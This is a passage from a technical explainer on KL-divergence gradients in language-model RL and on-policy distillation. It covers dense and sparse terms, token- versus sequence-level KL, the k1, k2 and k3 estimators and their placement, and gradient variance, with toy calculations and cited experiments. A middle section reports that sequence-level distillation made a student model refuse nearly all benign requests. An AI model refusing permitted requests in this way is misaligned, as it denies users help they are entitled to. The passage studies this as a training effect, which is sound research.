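This first removes E[∇C]. Neither the reward nor the reference depends on the policy's parameters, so ∇C is just the sum of the scores, and each score averages to zero. (Code that simply differentiates the sampled log-ratio therefore gets no KL gradient on average.)

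It then drops the products of scores with earlier costs. Since ∇log π(y|x) is the sum of the scores, the remaining piece multiplies every cost by every score. If k is earlier than t, the prefix hₜ already fixes cₖ, so the average of cₖ sₜ given that prefix is cₖ times the average of sₜ, which is zero. Changing a token cannot change a cost that the response has already incurred. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that dropping these products removes almost half of the terms from the estimate and leaves its average unchanged.

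What remains is

∇E[C] = E[Σₜ sₜ cₜ] + E[Σₜ sₜ Gₜ₊₁], with Gₜ₊₁ = Σₖ﹥ₜ cₖ − λ r(x, y).

The first average is the dense term, which pairs each token with its own cost, and the second is the sparse term, which pairs each token with all the later costs and the reward. The name "sparse" fits the reward, which arrives once per response, better than it fits the later KL costs, which arrive at every token.

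Finally, the dense term at a given prefix equals the gradient of the next-token KL. Writing out its average over the vocabulary gives

E[sₜ cₜ | hₜ] = Σᵥ ∇π(v|hₜ) log(π(v|hₜ) / π_ref(v|hₜ)).

Differentiating the next-token KL directly gives this same sum plus Σᵥ ∇π(v|hₜ), which is again zero. So this part can be computed from the two models' probabilities at that position, without sampling yₜ.

*MiniLLM* derived the same split in 2023 for distillation without a task reward. It called the two parts single-step and long-range, and computed the single-step part by summing over the vocabulary. Its motivation came from *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019), which studied game-like environments. One method in that paper already computed the expected imitation loss at the current step exactly and treated later losses as sampled rewards, although its loss left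 out the student's own log-probability. Li and colleagues added the task reward to the sampled part.

*MiniLLM* also tested how much the exact calculation helps when distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million. The exact calculation raised the Rouge-L score, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 23.7 to 24.6 on the test set and from 27.0 to 27.4 on the validation set. It also made training visibly less noisy. The gains are modest, as one might expect from a change that leaves the average gradient the same.

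### The dense term in logits

Let p be the policy's next-token distribution at some prefix, z its logits and q the reference's distribution. The softmax function has derivatives ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1[i = j] − pⱼ), and the derivative of the KL with respect to pᵢ is log pᵢ − log qᵢ + 1. Combining the two gives

∂KL/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(log pⱼ − log qⱼ + 1) − pⱼ(KL + 1) = pⱼ(log pⱼ − log qⱼ − KL),

where KL is the divergence of p from q at this prefix. A token's logit rises during training if its log-ratio is below the average log-ratio, and falls if it is above. The components add up to zero over the vocabulary, since raising all logits by the same amount would not change the probabilities.

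At the first token of the toy example, p is 0.5 for both tokens and q is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The log-ratios are −0.470 and 0.916, and their average, the KL, is 0.223. The gradient component for A is therefore 0.5 × (−0.470 − 0.223) = −0.347, and for B it is +0.347. Training subtracts the gradient of a loss, so the dense term on its own raises the logit of A. If training sampled the first token instead, a rollout starting with A would give an estimate of −0.235 for A's component, and one starting with B would give −0.458. These estimates average to −0.347, the same value the formula gives without sampling noise.

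Li and colleagues describe the dense term as having no sampling variance, given the context. Calculating it exactly removes the noise from choosing the current token, but the earlier tokens are still sampled, so the dense term for the whole response varies between rollouts. For example, at the second position, the policy and the teacher disagree after an A but agree exactly after a B. The logit of A after an A has a dense gradient of −0.549 when the rollout starts with A and zero when it starts with B, and each case occurs in half the rollouts.

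The same paper also mistakenly lists standard SFT as the special case in which only the dense term is active. That case is on-policy distillation, because the dense term is the gradient of a reverse KL at prefixes generated by the policy, while SFT minimises a forward KL at prefixes from the demonstrations. Averaged over the reference's choice of token, the SFT gradient for logit j is pⱼ − qⱼ, without the factor pⱼ that appears in the dense term.

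In the toy example, this makes little difference at the first token, where the SFT gradient for A is −0.3, but it matters much more for tokens to which the policy gives low probability. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.5. The forward-KL gradient for that token's logit is −0.499, and the reverse-KL gradient is −0.007, about seventy times smaller.

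Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that this slows learning when the logits are free parameters. If the policy starts with a tiny probability p₀ for a token that the teacher favours, forward KL can raise it in a number of updates that grows with log(1/p₀), while reverse KL needs a number that grows roughly as a power of 1/p₀. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to complete code that used Python interfaces released after the model. On prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL soon matched the teacher's success rate at naming the interface, and reverse KL was much slower. They computed both divergences over the full vocabulary, so the slowness did not come from failing to sample the correct token, and even an exact gradient can be very small. When the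 student already had some competence at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better.

### The first token of the toy example

The sparse term can change the direction of an update. For example, with the teacher as reference and λ = ln 9, the optimal policy starts with B 55.6% of the time. The untrained student starts with B half the time, so a step towards the optimum should lower the logit of A.

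The score for that logit is +0.5 if the first token is A and −0.5 if it is B. After an A, no reward is possible, and the expected KL at the second token is 0.511. After a B, the KL at the second token is zero, and the student earns the reward half the time, which makes the expected cost −λ/2 = −1.099. The sparse term is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−1.099) = 0.128 + 0.275 = +0.402 (after rounding).

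Adding the dense term of −0.347 gives a gradient of +0.056. Since training subtracts the gradient, the logit of A falls and the policy moves towards B, as it should.

In real training, nobody can average over all responses, and single rollouts give very different estimates:

| Rollout | Sparse estimate | Dense term plus sparse estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.294 | −0.640 |
| AB | +0.805 | +0.458 |
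| BA | 0 | −0.347 |
| BB | +1.099 | +0.752 |
| Average | +0.402 | +0.056 |

Two of the four responses push the policy in the wrong direction. The standard deviation across rollouts is 0.57, ten times the average gradient, and all of it comes from the sparse term. A baseline would reduce this spread, but the example still shows why an exact dense term does not make the whole gradient precise.

Strauss and colleagues prove that, for pure imitation, the full gradient at a prefix equals the dense gradient towards an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token is the original teacher's probability multiplied by exp(−F) and rescaled, where F is the KL that the current policy would incur after that token. The same algebra covers a task reward, with a further factor of exp(λR), where R is the expected reward after the token. At the first token of the toy example, F is 0.511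 after an A and 0 after a B, while R is 0 after an A and 0.5 after a B. Before rescaling, the teacher's probability is therefore multiplied by 0.6 for A (from the later KL) and by 3 for B (from the reward).

| Terms in the gradient | Gradient for the logit of A | Probability of B that the update aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Dense only | −0.347 | 20.0% |
| Dense and later KL | −0.219 | 29.4% |
| Dense and reward | −0.072 | 42.9% |
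| Dense, later KL and reward | +0.056 | 55.6% |

The student is at 50%, so the sign of the gradient depends on whether the target is above or below 50%. With all the terms included, the target equals the final optimum. This is a coincidence, because the factors depend on how the student currently behaves at the second token and will change as it learns.

Keeping the exact next-token KL and the reward but dropping the later KL gives a gradient of −0.072 (third row). The update then raises the probability of A, moving it away from the optimum.

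### The discount γ and the shortcut γ = 0

Li and colleagues allow partial use of the later KL costs through a discount γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ₊₁ = Σₖ﹥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ cₖ − λ r(x, y)

The discount applies only to the KL penalties, so the reward reaches every token at full weight. With γ = 1, the gradient is exact. With γ = 0, each token receives its own KL gradient and the reward. In the toy example, the gradient for the logit of A is −0.072 + 0.128γ, which has the correct sign only when γ is above 0.56.

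The choice between the two extremes is the choice between sequence-level and token-level KL. The KL between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the next-token KLs along the policy's own rollouts. For the toy student, this is 0.223 at the first token plus half of 0.511 at the second, or 0.479 in total. The gradients differ because that half is the student's probability of starting with A, which also depends on the policy. A token-level loss treats the prefixes as fixed and differentiates only the KL at each one. A sequence-level loss also accounts for how each token changes later prefixes. Tang and Munos therefore describe token-level losses as giving a partial gradient at best, and they identify popular open-source training libraries that use them. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, treats the choice as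 a question of temporal credit, namely whether to multiply each token's score by its own log-ratio alone or by a sum that includes the later ones.

For pure imitation, ignoring later KL is harmless at the end of training if the policy can represent the teacher, because copying the teacher at every prefix makes every next-token KL zero. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that such updates converge to the teacher when the student has separate parameters for each state and keeps visiting every state.

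A reward changes this. Suppose the toy student trains with γ = 0 until it settles. After an A it matches the teacher, and after a B it writes a second B 90% of the time, as at the true optimum. But the first-token update counts the expected reward of 0.9 after a B and ignores the 0.368 nats of KL the student incurs at the second token to get it. After first moving the wrong way, the student overshoots and ends up starting with B 64.4% of the time instead of 55.6%. Its expected reward is 0.58, above the optimum's 0.50, but its KL from the teacher is 0.70 nats instead of 0.51, and the combined objective falls from 0.588 to 0.572. This drop is small, but it comes from a bias, so more rollouts would not remove it, and any γ below 1 leaves some bias.

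More seriously, the shortcut may not minimise any function. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that summing next-step imitation gradients over the student's own trajectories does not, in general, produce the gradient of a function. The toy example shows this with two logits, the logit of A at the first token and the logit of A after an A. Raising the first logit makes the state after an A more common, which changes the update to the second logit at a rate of −0.137. Under γ = 0 with no reward, changing the second logit has no effect on the update to the first. These two effects would be equal if both updates were slopes of one function. Including the later KL in the first logit's update restores the missing −0.137.

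Omitting the later terms can keep the policy from converging once there is a reward. Czarnecki and colleagues built a small environment in which the teacher could distinguish two states but the student had to use the same parameter for both. Combining step-by-step imitation with the reward made the student's policy oscillate forever. The policy converged when they treated the imitation loss at the next step as an additional penalty, which amounts to restoring the later terms. Language models share parameters across contexts far more extensively than this student did, but they will not necessarily oscillate. Czarnecki and colleagues note that practitioners often lower the learning rate over time or stop training early, either of which could hide the problem.

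### When later KL misleads the early tokens

The later KL is less essential than the toy example suggests, because part of its help there is luck. It initially pushes the student away from A because the student has not yet learned to follow the teacher after an A, a disagreement that will disappear with training. The exact gradient gives the best direction for a small step from the current policy, so its signal for each early token depends on how the student currently behaves after that token, including mistakes that the student will soon correct.

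With a longer response, the effect can reverse the imitation signal. Suppose three more tokens followed an initial A instead of one, and the teacher gave A a probability of 0.9 at each. For pure imitation, the later KL would contribute 3 × 0.128 ≈ +0.383 to the first token's gradient, outweighing the dense term of −0.347. The student's probability of A would initially fall, even though the teacher gives it a probability of 0.8.

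Strauss and colleagues call this tendency a future agreement bias and analyse it on a very similar task. The student has to walk down a binary tree of depth L to its leftmost leaf by choosing A at every step. The teacher nearly always chooses A, but if the first step was B, it chooses at random from then on, as the untrained student does. With sequence-level KL, a single update makes the student almost certain to start with B, and the number of updates it needs to recover grows exponentially in L². With token-level KL, the student learns the task in about L log L updates. A transformer trained on a tree of depth 15 behaved the same way. Under sequence-level KL, it matched the teacher at the last positions before it corrected its first step.

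They found a more practical case in safety training. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. Sequence-level distillation made the student refuse nearly all the benign requests, while token-level distillation brought its refusal rate closer to the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal has begun, whereas they can differ at every token of a helpful answer. The over-refusal also appeared with a pair of Gemma models.

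*MiniLLM* had a related problem, in that its long-range term favoured short responses and could lead the student to produce empty ones, because a response that stops early incurs no further KL. Dividing the later log-ratios by the number of tokens they covered solved much of this. Without that correction, the test score in the GPT-2 experiment fell from 24.6 to 14.7, a far larger effect than the exact single-step calculation had. With the correction, however, the method no longer follows the exact gradient of the sequence-level KL.

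The bias can be useful if the tokens that lead to agreement also lead to correct answers. Strauss and colleagues give the example of a task with two valid approaches, where the teacher prefers one but the student can already complete the other. Sequence-level KL trains the student towards the approach it can complete, while token-level KL trains it towards the one the teacher prefers. They showed this in a modified tree and in arithmetic experiments. None of these results includes a task reward. A correctness reward would penalize needless refusals and wrong turns in the tree, but only after the student had sampled enough better responses to learn from the reward.

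### Evidence on the choice of γ

Li and colleagues report no experiments and leave the comparison of γ values to future work, but *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the same discount in two small imitation tasks. Larger values generally produced noisier gradients, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target. The usual argument for accepting the bias of γ = 0 is that it avoids this noise, which the later costs add from every remaining token.

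In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a reward. Their reference is a moving average of the policy's recent weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and measured its average accuracy on seven question sets. Ordinary GRPO reached 31.2%, and GRPO with the moving reference and a token-level KL reached 34.8%. WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a sequence-level KL, reached 10.6%. They conclude that sequence-level KL does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. The gap is large, but the comparison is between whole methods, so some of it may come from differences other than the type of KL.

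Tang and Munos, by contrast, found that accounting for later tokens made it easier to keep the policy close to its reference. They also report that a correct KL gradient matters most when the divergence is large, as it is in on-policy distillation. The size of the divergence may partly explain why the two findings differ. If the reference stays close to the policy, the KL at later tokens is small, so ignoring it should introduce little bias. A distant teacher makes this later KL much larger, which increases both the bias of γ = 0 and the misleading early signals of γ = 1. A direct test would train the same model with the same teacher and reward at several values of γ, then compare the final reward, the final KL and the noise during training.

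## Estimating the KL term from sampled tokens

Computing the dense term exactly requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and vocabularies can now have well over 100,000 tokens. Training code therefore often keeps only the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to each token the policy generated. Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* explained how to estimate the KL from such samples, and is the source of three formulas known as k1, k2 and k3. The post was about measuring the KL, but developers later used the same formulas in training objectives. There the gradient matters more than the value, and a formula can give the correct value but the wrong gradient, or the reverse.

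### k1, k2 and k3

Let w = π_ref(yₜ|hₜ) / π(yₜ|hₜ) be the ratio of the two probabilities for the sampled token. The three estimates are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the token's cost cₜ from the derivation of the gradient. Its average over the policy's tokens is the next-token reverse KL by definition, but single values vary a lot. As *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out, the resulting estimate can even be negative, which a KL never is. k2 is never negative, but its average only approximates the KL. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Over the policy's samples, w averages to Σᵥ π(v|hₜ) π_ref(v|hₜ)/π(v|hₜ) = 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. k3 is never negative either, because log w is at most w − 1.

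At the first token of the toy example, the student gives both tokens 0.5 and the teacher gives A 0.8:

| First token | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.470 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| Average | 1 | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.223 |

The true KL is 0.223, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too high. k3 also varies much less here, with a standard deviation of 0.09 against 0.69 for k1, but this advantage depends on the two models being fairly close. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, then w is 500, k3 is 493 and k1 is −6.2. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the standard deviation of k3 would then be about seventy times that of k1.

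### Placement in the loss or in the reward

As with the full objective, the product rule splits the gradient of an estimate k at a fixed prefix into two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k sₜ],

where sₜ is the score of the sampled token, as before. Each of the two common placements keeps only one of these parts. A developer who adds βk to the loss lets the software differentiate it. The software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it computes ∇k and misses the second part. A developer who subtracts βk from the reward treats k as a plain number with no derivative, and the policy gradient then multiplies it by the score. That gives the second part and misses the first. InstructGPT used k1 in the reward, and GRPO uses k3 in the loss.

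For the logit of A at the first toy token, the score is +0.5 after an A and −0.5 after a B, and the exact reverse-KL gradient is −0.347. If each token's score multiplies only that token's own estimate, the placements give:

| Estimate and placement | A sampled | B sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.235 | −0.458 | −0.347 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
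| k1 in the reward | −0.235 | −0.458 | −0.347 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.065 | −0.158 | −0.047 |

If k1 is added to the loss, its gradient is the score, which averages to zero. The penalty therefore adds noise without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β. When Tang and Munos tried to minimise a KL this way in a simulation with 100 possible responses, the KL rose, probably because the noise made the policy drift.

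**k2 in the loss.** The chain rule gives ∇k2 = k1 · sₜ, which is the sampled version of the dense term. k2 therefore gives the correct token-level gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, worked out how this gradient is distributed across the tokens in a response. The absolute values of its components over the logits sum to 2|k1|(1 − π(yₜ|hₜ)). Tokens to which the student assigns low probability therefore get larger updates than high-probability tokens with the same log-ratio. After they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the 10% of tokens with the largest log-ratios accounted for 75% of the total gradient size.

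**k3 in the loss.** Since ∇w = −w sₜ, the gradient of k3 is (1 − w) sₜ. The score averages to zero, and the factor w changes the average of the rest from the policy's tokens to the reference's:

E[∇k3 | hₜ] = −Σᵥ π(v|hₜ) w(v) ∇log π(v|hₜ) = −Σᵥ π_ref(v|hₜ) ∇log π(v|hₜ).

This is the gradient of the forward KL at that prefix, so the KL term in GRPO amounts to SFT on next tokens sampled from the reference, at prefixes sampled from the policy. The toy value of −0.300 equals the SFT gradient at the first token.

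Tang and Munos call k3's regularising effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term w − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average value of k3 unchanged but multiplies the strength of the regularisation by that constant. They also point out that the k3 gradient is not the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence. A sequence-level forward KL would take its prefixes from the reference, while k3 takes them from the policy.

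When the objective includes a reward, switching from reverse to forward KL changes the optimum. In Tang and Munos's simulation, using k3 in the loss led to the forward-KL optimum instead of the reverse-KL one. If each response in the toy example were a single choice, the probability of BB at β = 0.455 would settle at 0.618 instead of 0.500.

**k3 in the reward.** A penalty in the reward discourages the token that receives it. k1 is negative when the reference gives a token more probability than the policy does, so it acts as a bonus for that token. k3 penalises every token, and the penalty is very large for tokens that the reference favours and the policy rarely writes. Shah and colleagues show that the average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Close to the reference, the two nearly cancel, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. Further away, the average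 gradient can change sign and push the policy away from the reference. For example, if the policy gave A a probability of 0.2 and the reference gave it 0.8, the average gradient would be −0.444 + 0.600 = +0.156, and training would lower the policy's probability of A further.

### Corrected estimators

One remedy is to use the same estimate in both places, so that the gradient includes both terms of the product rule. For k3 in the toy example, the two terms, −0.300 and −0.047, add up to the correct −0.347.

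Zhang and Ba get the same result inside the loss. They multiply the estimate by r = π(yₜ|hₜ) / sg(π(yₜ|hₜ)), where sg tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. The value of r is always 1, but its gradient is the score. This gives two estimators with the right value and the right token-level gradient:

K3⁺⁺ = r · k3

K4 = r · sg(k1)

The gradient of K3⁺⁺ is (1 − w) sₜ + k3 · sₜ, which simplifies to k1 · sₜ. K4 and k2 have the same gradient, so all three formulas produce identical updates on every sampled token, and the choice between them only affects the KL value in the training log. Zhang and Ba also define K5, which estimates the forward KL. Its gradient is (1 − w) sₜ, the same as for k3 in the loss, so it suits developers who want GRPO's usual penalty and a KL value that matches it.

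All of this assumes that the current policy sampled the tokens, but in practice several updates often reuse one batch of rollouts. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, when the tokens come from any other source, k3 is still a nonnegative measure of divergence but does not estimate the KL in either direction. Zhang and Ba correct for this by multiplying each estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

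### From one token to a whole response

For a whole response, k1 in the reward normally gives the full sequence-level gradient, because the log-ratios of all the tokens are summed and the sum multiplies every token's score. In the loss, k2, K3⁺⁺ and K4 give only the dense term. For the first toy token, ignoring the task reward, k3 in the reward gives +0.081 on average, which has the wrong sign (the sequence-level value is −0.219).

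*What Broke & Why* describes k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as equivalent, which is true only if each token's score is multiplied by that token's own log-ratio and not by those of later tokens. Some systems meet this condition. Shao and colleagues report that Kimi K3 learned from its teachers through a reward of this kind, whose gradient points in the same direction as that of k2 in the loss except where the developers clipped the reward.

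The placements also settle on different policies. The next table adds k3 in the loss to the earlier toy results for the two levels of reverse KL, again with the teacher as reference, β = 0.455 and no sampling noise:

| KL term | Starts with B | B after B | Expected reward | Reverse KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (sequence-level reverse KL) | 55.6% | 90.0% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
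| k2 in the loss (token-level reverse KL) | 64.4% | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| k3 in the loss (token-level forward KL) | 62.4% | 82.2% | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Only the method in the first row maximises reward minus the sequence-level reverse KL. The first and second rows differ in the level of the KL, while the second and third differ in its direction. Replacing k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss changes both the level and the direction, which makes many published comparisons hard to interpret.

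*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly distinguishes response-level from token-level targets when the penalty is on distance from the sampling policy. The response-level target multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward. The token-level target multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β), where A is the token's advantage under the sampling policy.

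### What happens in training

Tang and Munos concluded from two experiments that a correct gradient matters most at large divergences. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, starting from the reference model. Putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL as using the correct gradient, presumably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when both are small.

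They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, with no task reward. Token-level k3 reduced the reverse KL only slightly. The token-level gradient of k2 reduced it steadily, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. They measured the sequence-level reverse KL, which k3 does not minimise, so the k3 student was not necessarily a worse model.

Shah and colleagues tested how the placements affect task performance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training problems, with the starting model as the reference and β between 0.05 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens and used a leave-one-out baseline. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, as an out-of-domain check, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

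Training with k1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at three of the four values of β, and for Qwen at some of them. The stable Qwen runs performed like runs without a KL term, as expected from the theory. Every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the high bias and variance of the resulting gradient.

Both k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher. Its average relative gains over k3 in the loss were:

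| Model | Mathematics | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

It is not clear why the larger gain was out of domain for one model and in mathematics for the other.

A shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1 suggests that having the correct gradient matters more than which estimator is used. Putting either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct, also beat putting k3 in the loss alone. The best results on mathematics came from k1 in the reward alone, and the best out-of-domain results came from k3 in both.

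These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β may restrain the policy more under one gradient than another. Performance fell as β rose under both stable placements. A Qwen3-4B model also did best with no KL term in an experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. Part of the advantage of putting k1 in the reward could therefore come from restraining the policy less. Shah and colleagues did find that policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, though they say this does not directly explain the difference in performance. Comparing runs that end at the same KL would be fairer.

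They also ran asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from rollouts by older versions of itself so that generation need not wait for each update. No placement of the KL term gives an unbiased gradient in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at lags of 5, 10 and 20 steps with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a KL term, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at a lag of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher in the final tests. A KL term that slightly reduces performance when rollouts are fresh may therefore be worth having when they are stale.

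### The dispute over sequence-level and token-level KL

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite placement for reasoning models, with the KL "token-wise in the loss, not added to the outcome reward". They accept that the sequence-level gradient is correct for the usual objective, but object that it penalises each token for all the divergence that follows, which can mean thousands of tokens in a long chain of reasoning. Their main evidence is WARP's poor result on search-engine questions, which comes from a comparison between whole methods.

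Shah and colleagues take reward minus the sequence-level reverse KL as the objective and ask which code follows its gradient, whereas Zhang and Ba care about final task performance and use the KL term to keep training stable, so they accept a biased gradient if the model ends up better. The responses also differ in length from the case Zhang and Ba have in mind. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for later KL terms to add up, although the Countdown runs allowed 4,096.

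An experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same model in three setups, with k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss, or k3 in the loss. The first two setups differ only in level, and the last two only in direction. All three would need the same advantage formula and the same correction for stale rollouts. Each would also need to be run at several response lengths and over a range of β wide enough to compare policies at equal KL. Shah and colleagues left out k2 because its value is biased, so their study lacks the token-level reverse-KL run needed to separate level from direction.

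Evidence on the effect of KL direction alone is mixed. When Zhang and Ba computed most of each token's KL exactly instead of sampling it, forward KL averaged 42.3% on the search-engine questions and reverse KL averaged 36.4%. Adding a term that spread probability towards less likely tokens raised reverse KL's average to 42.5%. Yao, Wang and colleagues found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) that reverse KL worked better on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They suspect that forward KL kept the model's choices more random than is useful for mathematics.

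Yao and colleagues also come closest to testing the level. They trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and compared GRPO with no KL, with KL in the loss and with KL in the reward. Training with KL in the reward collapsed on all three models. This is a reason for caution about the advice in *What Broke & Why* to keep the KL in the reward until libraries adopt a corrected k3. Shah and colleagues had used that placement successfully, but they did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

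GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards when it computes advantages. If the reward already includes the KL penalty, this division rescales the penalty too, so its weight varies from prompt to prompt. The effect is most extreme when every rollout in a group fails. The rewards then differ only in their KL penalties, and the division magnifies these differences to the size of a normal advantage, however small the KL coefficient β is.

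As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose computing the GRPO advantage from the task reward alone, then subtracting β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This keeps the sequence-level KL gradient out of the normalisation. They tested the method on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 63.9% with this method, 51.3% with KL in the loss and 53.1% with no KL. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with KL in the loss (46.5%) than with the proposed method (41.1%).

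The result for the largest model is evidence against a general rule that sequence-level KL cannot help with long responses. However, it does not isolate the effect of using sequence-level KL, because the direction of the KL probably changed too, since GRPO's usual loss term is k3. The new method also corrects its KL term for stale rollouts, which the usual loss term does not.

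## Variance and computing cost

A gradient estimator can be correct on average and still be too noisy to train with. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise but takes more computation. A method that lowers the variance is therefore worth using only if it takes less computation than the rollouts it replaces.

### Where the noise comes from

The reward is one source of noise, because every token in a rollout shares it. Suppose each response in the toy example continued with 1,000 more tokens, each A or B with probability 0.5, and the reward ignored them. The correct reward gradient for these tokens is zero. But with a baseline of 0.25, each successful rollout pushes each of their logits up or down by 0.375, and each failed rollout by 0.125. If each token has its own logit, these pushes have a total variance of about 47, compared with 0.031 for the first token, which does affect the reward.

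Sequence-level KL adds noise because each token's score multiplies the sum of all later log-ratios. If the log-ratios vary independently, the variance of this sum grows with the number of tokens left. Over a response of T tokens, the total variance is then of order T², even if a baseline removes the average of each sum, compared with order T when each score multiplies only its own log-ratio.

The log-ratios also depend on which token the policy sampled. Calculating their average over all possible next tokens exactly can remove some of this noise. The same method doesn't work for the reward, because seeing how another token would have affected it requires generating another response.

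### Baselines estimated from other rollouts

The earlier toy calculation used the true average reward, 0.25, as the baseline. In practice this average is unknown, so developers estimate it from the other rollouts for the same prompt. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the leave-one-out baseline is 0 for the success and 1/3 for each failure, which gives advantages of 1 and −1/3. Subtracting the group mean instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of the leave-one-out values.

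The next table shows the variance of the gradient for the log-odds of starting with B, averaged over a group of eight rollouts. The second prompt is an easier variant in which every response except AA earns the reward. The correct gradient is 0.125 for both prompts.

| Baseline | Only BB rewarded | All but AA rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0059 | 0.0215 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| True average reward | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

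Without a baseline, the easier prompt gives the noisier gradient, because most rollouts succeed and each success makes its own tokens more likely, whatever they are. The leave-one-out baseline removes this effect but adds noise because it averages only seven rewards. With groups of four, the added noise outweighs the benefit on the harder prompt, where the variance is 0.0130 with the baseline and 0.0117 without it.

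The group mean and leave-one-out baselines have the same noise relative to the gradient. The group mean has a lower variance, 0.0038, but it also shrinks the average gradient from 0.125 to 0.109. Neither baseline separates the tokens that mattered from those that didn't.

### How fast the noise can grow with length

Fu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the variance for imitation without a task reward. They assume that no log-ratio is larger than Bᵣ in absolute value and that no score vector is longer than Bₛ. The token-level estimator is a sum of T products, each at most BᵣBₛ, so its length is at most T·BᵣBₛ. The variance cannot exceed the average squared length, which gives

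Variance (token-level) ≤ T² Bᵣ² Bₛ².

The sequence-level estimator multiplies the sum of all the log-ratios by the sum of all the scores. Each sum can be T times as large as a single term, so

Variance (sequence-level) ≤ T⁴ Bᵣ² Bₛ².

Dropping the products of scores with earlier costs reduces the second bound to about a quarter of its size, but it remains of order T⁴. With only a task reward between 0 and 1, the sum of the scores would be multiplied by a single bounded number, so the bound would be of order T².

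The bounds describe the worst case, in which all the terms point in the same direction throughout the response. If the terms are independent, the growth is T² versus T, as above. The assumption about log-ratios can fail if the teacher gives almost no probability to a token that the student samples.

Fu and colleagues varied the discount γ in two small imitation tasks that involve moving along a line. In one, the policy starts at +2 and should reach −3, and the other is its mirror image. A network with about 4,000 parameters outputs the mean and spread of each move. The researchers trained one teacher per task and distilled both into a single student, with γ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and three random seeds. To measure gradient noise, they split each batch of 64 trajectories into eight parts and compared the parts' gradients.

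In several runs, the variance at γ = 0.75 or γ = 1 stayed at least ten times as high as at smaller values of γ. But the estimator has no baseline, so a well-designed sequence-level method would probably be less noisy than this experiment suggests.

### Importance weights on stale rollouts

When rollouts come from an older policy π_old, averages over them no longer match the current policy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give the exact correction for the KL, which multiplies each response's estimate by an importance weight:

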